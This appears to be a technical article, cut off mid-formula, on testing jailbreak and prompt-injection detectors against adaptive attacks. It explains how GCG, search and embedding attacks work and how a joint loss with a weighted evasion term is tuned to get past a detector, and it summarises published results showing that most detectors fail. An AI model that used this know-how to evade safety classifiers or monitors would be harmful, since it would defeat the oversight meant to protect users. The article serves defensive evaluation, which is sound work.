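# Testing jailbreak and harmful-content detectors against adaptive gradient-based attacks

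## What these detectors are and how they are scored

Companies train their large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or an attack on a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. People have found many, including role-play, riddles, requests in rare languages and strings of apparent gibberish. Developers therefore add detectors, which are classifiers that label a prompt, a response or a model's internal state as harmful or as a jailbreak. The target model is the model a detector protects. When the detector flags something, the system can block the prompt, cut off the reply or pass the exchange to a slower check.

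Tests of detectors vary a lot in difficulty. A detector may catch nearly every jailbreak in a published collection and still miss one built to evade it. In one family of such attacks, called gradient-based, a program with access to a model's internals uses calculus to compute which changes to a prompt would push the model, or the detector, towards the answer the attacker wants. If a detector withstands such an attack, the detector may be strong or the attack may have been weak, and the reader needs details of the test to tell which.

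### What a detector reads

Some detectors read only the prompt, before the target model responds. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small classifier of this kind. It reads up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and labels them benign or malicious. "Malicious" here means that the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful or would succeed. A direct request for something dangerous therefore counts as benign if it makes no such attempt.

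Other detectors read the model's reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one that Anthropic built by fine-tuning a language model. At each new token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once that estimate passes a set threshold. An attacker can defeat a detector that sees only the reply by having the target model disguise what it writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report attacks in which the model replaced the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the reply made sense only alongside the prompt. They responded by building a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. Human testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. The new rate is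 about half the old one, but this estimate is rough because testers found only two vulnerabilities in the new system.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token, rather than on text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. Probes need very little extra computation because the target model computes the activations anyway.

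Many prompt and response detectors are language models, usually called guard models. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates a guard model's two jobs, which are deciding whether a request is unsafe and deciding whether a response is unsafe given the request. The second decision should depend on what the response contains, not on features of the prompt that merely tend to accompany unsafe examples.

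### From a score to a decision

Nearly all of these detectors produce a number first and a verdict second. Write *s*(*x*) for the score that a detector gives to an item *x*, with higher scores for items that look more harmful. The detector flags *x* if *s*(*x*) > τ, where τ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Two rates describe the result:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the number of harmful items the detector flags divided by the number of all harmful items.
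- The false positive rate is the number of harmless items it flags divided by the number of all harmless items.

Lowering the threshold τ can reduce missed attacks but can also increase false alarms. Developers of large services strongly prioritise avoiding false alarms because almost all of their traffic is harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their combined classifier so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

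Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold τ runs from its highest value to its lowest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those at which a detector would block a third of its users. Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids this. The tester sets τ so that the detector flags, say, 1% of harmless items, then measures the share of harmful items it catches.

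The two measures can disagree sharply. For example, a test set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts contains 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Detector A scores 90 of the harmful prompts above every harmless one, and each of the other 10 above exactly 500 harmless ones, so it orders 90 × 1,000 + 10 × 500 = 95,000 pairs correctly. Detector B scores 50 harmless prompts highest, then all 100 harmful ones, then the remaining 950 harmless ones, so it also orders 100 × 950 = 95,000 pairs correctly.

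| | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

On a test set with 1,000 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms. Detector A catches 90 attacks within that limit, while detector B raises all ten false alarms before it catches any attacks. Someone who could tolerate 50 false alarms would prefer B, because it catches more attacks than A at that limit.

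Detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. On a private English-language benchmark, Meta measured an AUROC of 0.987 for the first version of Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the second. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

Each of these numbers depends on the attacks and harmless items used in the test, as well as on the detector. One of the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 2.4% of prompts made with published jailbreak techniques and, at the same threshold, 87.9% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Another probe, which they selected for further work, also missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, but it missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

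### When an attack counts as a success

Recall describes the detector, but an attacker cares whether the target model gave a harmful answer. The usual measure of that is the attack success rate, whose parts Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester starts with a set of harmful requests. An attack turns each request into a new prompt, for instance by adding a suffix, a string of tokens at the end. The target model responds, and a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, marks the response 1 if it meets the criteria for success and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is the share of responses marked 1.

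That share depends on the judge's decisions, which can be wrong, and on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on every request. Its success rate is 5% if each request gets one try, but about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if a request counts as a success when any of 50 independent tries works. Chouldechova and colleagues object that published comparisons often put such different rates side by side. A success rate means very little unless the judge and the number of tries are also reported.

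With a detector in place, an attack succeeds only if its prompt draws a harmful answer from the target model and keeps the detector's score below τ. If the prompt scores below τ but the model refuses or answers with nonsense, the detector has missed the prompt, but the attack has still failed.

### What the attacker can see

The attacks that somebody can run depend on what that person can observe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

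- With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients through it.
- With score-only access, the attacker can send any input and gets back numbers, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each label or token, but sees nothing inside.
- With text-only access, the attacker sees just the final output: the written reply, or a bare label with no confidence attached.

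NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and "gray-box" for a range of cases between full knowledge and almost none. It also notes that scores alone are very useful to an attacker, who can change an input slightly, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient without seeing the weights.

An attacker can have different levels of access to the target model and the detector. For example, a company might put a secret detector in front of a model whose weights anyone can download, which gives the attacker white-box access to the model but text-only access to the detector. A test report therefore needs to include both levels of access to describe the attacker fully.

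### Input gradients, and why text resists them

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from some desired output. Developers train a model by computing how the loss would change if they nudged each weight, then nudging all the weights in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the input to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input changes. The attacker repeatedly replaces *x* with *x* − η∇ₓ*L*(*x*), where *x* is the input, *L* is the loss and η is a small step size.

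Gradient-based attacks work directly on images because a picture is a grid of brightness values, and each can be raised or lowered slightly. If the gradient entry for one value is −2, raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that this makes it unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that an attacker cannot directly compute a gradient with respect to a discrete input. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) illustrates the problem of measuring distance with the word "not", which can reverse a sentence's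 meaning when inserted.

The second problem has a partial workaround. A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and embeddings do have gradients. But a small step from one token's embedding usually lands on a point that isn't the embedding of any token. The nearest real token may be far away, and the gradient predicts well only near the point where the attacker computed it. The attacker also can't try every suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

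Attackers therefore use the gradient to pick out token swaps that might lower the loss, then run the model on a batch of them to find out which ones do. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard attack of this type, works this way. Against a detector, the loss needs one term for getting the harmful answer and another for escaping the flag. The gradient is often a poor guide to which swaps will work. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. When a gradient attack fails in a test, the reason may have nothing to do with the detector.

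### Detectors that use gradients themselves

Some detectors also compute gradients, but they use them to classify prompts rather than to attack a model. A detector's use of gradients does not indicate whether it can withstand gradient-based attacks.

GradSafe (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients with respect to the model's weights rather than the input. It pairs the incoming prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how training on that pair would change the weights. For unsafe prompts, these changes point in similar directions in certain parts of the network. The detector's score is the average cosine similarity (1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated) between the prompt's gradient and a stored reference. The researchers built this reference from only two safe and two unsafe prompts. GradSafe flags any prompt that scores above 0.25. On ToxicChat, a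 set of real user prompts, it caught 66.7% of the unsafe ones, while Llama Guard caught 39.6%. About three quarters of each detector's flags were correct.

A later retest shows how much such figures depend on the harmless examples. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja et al., 2026) applied GradSafe to multi-turn conversations, scoring three user turns at a time. The AUROC was 0.98 against harmless conversations written by a language model, but 0.76 against real ones from WildChat. The threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, which would make the detector useless in practice. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

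*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) screens the input prompt using a "refusal loss", the probability that the target model does not refuse the prompt. It estimates this by sampling ten replies and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it adds small random shifts to the prompt's embedding, samples again, and estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes. This gradient tends to be larger for malicious prompts, so the system flags prompts whose gradient exceeds a threshold. The procedure can take 110 replies per prompt. With the threshold set to allow at most 5% false positives on a validation set, it caught 74.3% of attacks on the model Vicuna, averaged over six attack methods, and flagged 3.4% of harmless test prompts.

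Hu and colleagues also revised three of the attacks to target Gradient Cuff. Revising GCG, which uses gradients, lowered its detection rate on Vicuna only from 89.2% to 88.0%. PAIR uses no gradients; one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. Revising PAIR lowered its detection rate from 69.4% to 35.6%.

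## What makes an attack adaptive, and why evaluators ask for it

When Hu, Chen and Ho revised three existing attacks to target Gradient Cuff, they turned them into adaptive attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give a definition with three conditions:

- The attacker designs the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence.
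- The attacker uses knowledge of that defence.
- Nothing limits the attacker except the threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can see, change and spend.

The tester must design the attack after the detector is fixed, because a defender who sees the attack first can tune the detector to it. If the defender changes the detector after the test, even by moving its threshold, the tester has to design an attack on the new version. The tester must also base at least one choice in the attack, such as the loss, the starting point or the search method, on knowledge of the detector.

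Testers often use "adaptive" for attacks that don't meet this definition. One is the static attack, a fixed set of prompts made earlier, usually against other models. A less obvious case is an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence, since an attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that researchers commonly reuse such attacks without working out how to change them for the new defence.

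The other common case is a generic optimiser. In its original form, GCG searches for a suffix that makes the target model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. It may run for hundreds of steps on each prompt, which can make it look tailored, but its loss doesn't include the detector. An attack isn't adaptive to a detector if it would produce the same prompts with that detector removed. PAIR isn't adaptive either, unless the detector's verdicts are part of the feedback that guides its rewriting.

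Testers also have to decide how to combine several attacks. Write *S*(*a*, *x*) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *x*, and 0 if it fails. One option is to report the success rate of the best single attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each item separately, which for *n* requests gives

(1/*n*) Σₓ maxₐ *S*(*a*, *x*).

Suppose one attack works on 40 of 100 requests and another works on 30 of the remaining 60. The best single attack succeeds 40% of the time, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 70% of the requests.

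### Lessons from image classifiers

The demand for adaptive attacks comes largely from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, taken from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker:

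- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and weights.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and the training method but not the weights, and so trains a similar detector on other data and attacks that.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Against the attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple images. The table gives results for three detectors on images of handwritten digits. The last column shows the average distance between the original image and the altered one, which was 2.05 with no detector.

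| Detector | Flagged, attacker unaware of detector | Attack success, attacker aiming at detector | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network that labels images natural or adversarial | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Check for unstable answers when random parts of the network are off | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

An attacker who knew about the top two detectors beat them every time, with only slightly larger changes to the image. A tester who looked only at the first column of results would have called both detectors nearly perfect.

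The detector in the bottom row held up best, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. Their first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to their own loss function, in which the term for evading the detector varied so much in size that the optimiser could not balance it against the other terms. They then wrote a different loss that favoured images to which many randomly thinned copies of the network gave the same wrong label, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had published the first attempt, readers would have seen a fairly good result for the detector in an adaptive test with full knowledge of the defence.

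Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of published defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them using techniques that were already well known. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attack worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

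One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores shift. Its designers expected adversarial examples to be fragile, and reported that it caught 71.4% of them. They had also tried an attack that optimised images to survive the noise. Tramèr and colleagues worked out from the detector's formula that existing attacks triggered it because they produced images whose scores either barely favoured one class or favoured it far too strongly. They then looked for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The main version of the detector flagged 17% of these. When they added optimisation against the noise, it flagged none, which was below its false alarm rate on ordinary images.

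Adaptive attacks did not always reduce a defence's accuracy to zero. To Tramèr and colleagues, the team behind another detector seemed to have done everything right. A better loss function lowered the detector's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, both at a false positive rate of 5%. Tramèr and colleagues thought further attacks were unlikely to lower these figures much. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

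### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argued in October 2025 that researchers working on language models had forgotten all this. Most papers proposing a defence against jailbreaks replayed fixed prompt sets or ran generic optimisers on small budgets. They took 12 published defences and attacked each with the methods that they expected to work best, drawing on four families:

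- Gradient-based attacks, for which they used GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attack prompts, receives a score for each, and is itself trained to score higher.
- Search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising candidates and its weights stay fixed.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which adjust the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks. The search attack beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, another training-based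 defence, failed on every request when the attacker used reinforcement learning.

Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The search attack had access only to each detector's scores. Nasr and colleagues ran these tests in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI assistant handles email, calendars and travel bookings. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The static attack is a single fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

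| Detector | Static attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a static test giving a misleading result. It stopped the fixed template every time, but the search attack still succeeded in 71% of scenarios, compared with 100% without a detector. With three other models as the assistant, PIGuard lowered the attack's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. But it also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

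The static test was enough to show a problem with PromptGuard and Model Armor, without an adaptive attack. The fixed template succeeded almost as often with either detector in place as it did against the undefended assistant.

These detector results concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a calendar entry, to make the model act against the user. The instruction may be only to send an ordinary-looking email, and many of the successful examples resembled routine office notes, which contain few signs of an attack for a detector to find. A request for weapon instructions is harmful in itself, so a detector of harmful content might withstand attacks better than these four did, but we can't tell from this experiment.

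None of the four detectors faced a gradient-based attack either. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on text and used GCG on only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. They regard human attackers as the strongest. People succeeded in every scenario of the competition, including the 29 that the search attack was also run on, where it broke 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search attack had one run. Of the three people who each attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

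### The argument for adaptive testing

The case for demanding adaptive attacks has three premises:

1. Attackers will learn about the defence.
2. A claim that a defence is secure is a claim about the worst case, meaning the best attack that the threat model allows.
3. An attack designed without regard to the defence says little about how the best attack would do.

These premises imply that only attacks aimed at the defence are evidence of its security. Each is plausible, but the premises and the conclusion need some qualification.

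The first premise is a rule from cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Designs leak, and secrecy is hard to restore. A company that keeps its detector private may reply that its attackers have far less to work with, and they do have fewer options if they can't read the weights.

But attackers may not need to know much about a defence. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, a search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave it full information about the method. The people in the competition didn't know which defences they faced, or whether they faced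 any. The argument for adaptive testing therefore needs only a weaker premise, that attackers can try things and see what happens.

The second premise is true as a definition of "secure", but whether a detector's owner needs that kind of security depends on the threat. If one person finds a prompt that extracts dangerous instructions and posts it online, anyone can use it, so the worst case soon becomes common. For a service that mainly wants less abuse from people who copy old jailbreaks from forums, recall on old jailbreaks is a reasonably good measure of a detector. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

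They give the attacker a lot of computing power and do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. This is standard in security research, but it leaves out measures that depend on counting attempts. Against PIGuard with Gemini, the search attack needed a median of 46 queries to find its first success, counting only the scenarios in which it succeeded. A provider that suspended accounts after a handful of flagged messages might stop many such searches, although the attacker could open more accounts. The experiment did not include suspensions.

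The third premise has the best evidence. A failed attack is weaker evidence that a detector works the more often the same attack would fail against a useless detector. With GPT-5 Mini as the assistant and no detector, AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded in 0% of scenarios, so any detector added to GPT-5 Mini would get a perfect score on that test, even one that never flags anything. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended assistant 75% of the time, so a detector that stopped it would have prevented attacks that otherwise succeed.

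An attack that ignores the detector and succeeds is still good evidence that the detector is weak. Carlini and Wagner found this with a detector that reads a classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images, which made it unusable.

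A failed adaptive attack also proves little by itself. The 2020 tests showed this, since nearly all of the thirteen defences had already survived an adaptive attack by their own designers. An attack can fail because of a badly chosen loss, too few steps, or gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless without removing the weakness. A reader who saw only Gradient Cuff's result against the revised GCG, and not the one against the far more effective revised PAIR, would have overestimated the defence.

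Any successful attack can be evidence against a detector. A failed attack is evidence for the detector only to the extent that it would have beaten a worse one. An attack designed for the detector being tested is more likely to meet that condition, but the tester still has to show that it can beat at least one detector.

### The case that filters already work

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, judged detectors much more favourably. They pointed out that jailbreak papers usually report success against models without filters, while companies run their models behind them. Published success rates may therefore exaggerate the danger.

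To find out, they collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to seven target models, though not every method to every model, and ran six detectors on the results. Five of the detectors checked both prompts and replies, while the sixth, GradSafe, checked only prompts. They report a pass rate, the share of cases in which the detector flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

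Most pass rates were low. TAP, a method in which one language model generates and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded against Mistral 7B on 98% of requests when no filter was present. Only 8% of its cases passed Llama Guard, and 1% passed OpenAI's o3 model acting as a detector. A case counts as a pass even if the target model refused the request, so the share of attacks that both passed the detector and worked can't be higher than the pass rate and may be lower.

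The methods that evaded a detector more often tended to be worse at getting harmful answers. CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, passed OpenAI's moderation filter 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, but it succeeded on only 42% of requests even without a filter. Xin and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and evasion, which is plausible because a disguise that fools the detector may also confuse the target model. If the trade-off is general, even an attacker who knows all about the detector has to accept either less effective attacks or more frequent detection.

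Llama Guard provides the most persuasive evidence. On prompts with no jailbreak applied, it caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, which were difficult because they covered the same topics. It also did well on jailbreaks that had worked. The results in the revised version of Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) imply that, among jailbreaks a GPT-4 judge counted as successes on Mistral 7B, Llama Guard flagged the prompts of about 88% for TAP and 78% for DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking pieces. PromptGuard had even higher detection rates, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so those rates don't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

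These results depend on the attacks using no knowledge of the filters. The researchers ran each method from its official code, and the revised paper states that the main tests did not assume attackers who were aware of the filters. Carlini and Wagner call such attackers zero-knowledge. This includes the method called "Adaptive Attack", which adapts a prompt template to the target model, then searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its reply with a word such as "Sure". It succeeded on 99% of requests against Mistral 7B with no filter, but Llama Guard and OpenAI's filter each flagged all of its prompts. GCG was not among the ten methods tested.

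The 2026 version adds a small test of an attacker who does take the filter into account. Xin and colleagues changed TAP's stopping rule. The original attack stops when a judge gives the target model's reply the top score for harmfulness, while the revised attack continues until the reply also passes OpenAI's moderation filter. With the filter in place, the original succeeded on 28.4% of requests and the revised attack on 88.3%. With no filter, the success rate was 97.6%, so the filter lowered the original attack's success rate by 69 percentage points and the revised attack's by 9. The revised attack used no gradients and had no access to the filter's weights, and it needed only a pass or fail from the filter on each reply.

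This is also a better test of the trade-off than a comparison between CodeChameleon and TAP, which differ in many ways besides how well they evade detection. Here the same method had to satisfy both the filter and the judge, and its success rate fell by about a tenth, a real but modest drop. The test covered only one attack, one filter and one target model. OpenAI's filter had also missed 23% of the plain harmful prompts, so a detector with higher recall, such as Llama Guard, might have reduced the success rate further.

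Xin and colleagues interpret the result as support for filters, because the revised attack needed an average of 3.42 rounds, compared with 2.03 for the original. The extra rounds could help a company that watches for repeated suspicious attempts, but one or two more rounds per request adds little work for an attacker running the search automatically.

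## How a gradient attack on a detector is set up

A gradient-based attack needs an estimate of how each possible change to the prompt would affect the detector's score, whereas the revised TAP attack needed only a pass or fail from the filter. Testers usually start from GCG and add a term for the detector to its loss.

### The GCG search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, using suffixes of 20 tokens. The attacker writes down the opening words of a compliant reply and uses the loss

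*L*_adv(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*\* | *x*),

where *x* is the prompt including the suffix, *y*\* is the chosen opening, and *p* is the probability that the target model begins its reply that way. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when this probability is 1%, and 0 when the model is certain to begin with *y*\*.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the model's response because a request has many possible answers, and a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply. Their target openings also restate the request, because a suffix optimized only for the word "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

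Each step of the search then works as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss. For every position in the suffix, this gives an estimate of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt and computes the real loss.
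4. It makes the swap with the lowest real loss and starts again.

In step 3, GCG picks the swap with the lowest measured loss, which may not be the one the gradient ranked first. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and, by the gradient's estimate, one swap will lower it by 0.9 and another by 0.4. When the program runs the model on both prompts, the first may have a loss of 2.3 and the second a loss of 1.8, so GCG makes the second swap. The gradient still helps the search as long as its shortlist is better than a random selection. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 640,000 possible single swaps, and GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of them at each step.

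Small changes to this procedure can greatly affect how often it succeeds. An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical but chooses one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues used both methods, with the same number of tests, to try to make models output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%, so a tester who used it alone would have thought Llama 2 almost immune.

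The compute budget also matters. Zou and colleagues tested 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 prompts per attack. A tester who runs 500 steps with 64 swaps at each tests only an eighth as many prompts, so the number of steps alone is not enough to compare the two attacks. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, therefore records the number of times the model runs, the time taken and the number of arithmetic operations. It also separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to sample replies to it.

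The same toolbox also corrects a less visible fault in tokenisation. GCG edits a list of tokens, but most attackers can send only text, which the model's tokeniser splits into tokens again. The new tokens may differ from the ones GCG optimised, especially where the suffix meets the surrounding text. Earlier programs checked only the suffix, so they missed differences at its edges. In 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation rejected 2% more candidates than existing programs did, and the extra rejections affected 94% of the runs. Together with other tokenisation fixes, this raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, without changing the algorithm or the weights.

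Researchers have since developed other search methods. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) gets its candidates from a generative model instead of the gradient and reports higher success rates with readable text.

### Attacks on embeddings

An attacker who can feed numbers directly into the model doesn't need to search over tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, add a few artificial embeddings *e* after the request and repeatedly apply

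*e* ← *e* − α · sign(∇ₑ*L*),

where α is the step size. GCG changes one token per step, after testing hundreds of candidates. This attack changes every number at every position in each step, and Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the numbers could move.

Their attacks succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests for every model and suffix length when they optimised a separate attack for each request. This measure is generous, because an attack counted as successful if the output at any step of the optimisation contained no stock refusal phrases, so some nonsense may count. Attacks on embeddings are also fast. The one in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 1,731 seconds for a set of six text attacks that included GCG. Across the models tested, its success rates had a correlation of 0.87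 with those of the text attacks.

The drawback is that the optimised embeddings usually match no tokens in the vocabulary, as *MixAT* (2025) notes, so nobody can type them. Replacing each with the nearest real token rarely helps. In the experiments of *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), this replacement changed the embeddings too much for the attack to work.

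A successful attack on embeddings therefore doesn't show that any text would beat the detector. A failed attack could be strong evidence in the detector's favour, because every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best attack on embeddings is at least as good as the best attack with text. But the attack the tester ran may have been much weaker than the best possible one.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports an attack of this kind on a detector alone. The attack altered the embeddings of 2,000 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless remarks about minority groups, to change the verdict of Llama Guard 2. It succeeded on 1,609 of them, or 80%. Without any attack, Llama Guard 2 labelled only 69% of a smaller sample correctly. The altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, so nobody can read them to check whether a toxic statement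 is still toxic.

Embeddings are also harder to use in an attack when the detector is a separate model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that different models have different embedding spaces, so an embedding optimised for one has no direct use in another. A tester can use one set of artificial embeddings against both a target model and a probe that reads its activations, but an attack on a target model and a separate guard model normally has to produce text that both can take as input.

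### The joint objective

Testers usually combine the aims of getting a harmful answer and avoiding the flag in a joint objective:

*L* = *L*_adv + λ*L*_evasion.

*L*_adv is GCG's original loss, which is lower for prompts that make the target model start to comply. *L*_evasion is lower for prompts that look harmless to the detector, and in the simplest case it is the detector's score *s*(*x*). In GCG, the program uses the joint loss instead of the original one, both to draw up the shortlist and to test the swaps.

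If the attack uses only *L*_evasion, the target model may still refuse the prompt, a risk that *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes for this kind of attack.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two aims. If λ is 2, a decrease of 1 in *L*_evasion offsets an increase of up to 2 in *L*_adv. The table illustrates this with invented results from 100 attacks at each of three weights.

| λ | Draw a harmful answer with no detector | Escape the detector | Do both |
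|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 70 | 55 |
| 5 | 6 | 98 | 5 |

At λ = 0, nearly all the attacks work on the target model, but the detector catches them. At λ = 5, nearly all evade the detector, but the target model refuses or writes nonsense. A tester who tried only these two weights would report that the guarded system stopped at least 95% of attacks, even though attacks with a better λ would have beaten it more than half the time.

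The right value of λ depends on the detector, because evasion terms differ in scale. A probability can't exceed 1, while a sum of squared distances can run into the thousands. The tester has to try several values and compare how many attacks both elicit harmful output and evade the detector.

The form of the evasion term also matters. If *L*_evasion is the raw score, the search keeps trying to lower it even when the detector has stopped flagging the prompt, at the expense of the harmful answer. An alternative is

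*L*_evasion = max(0, *s*(*x*) − τ),

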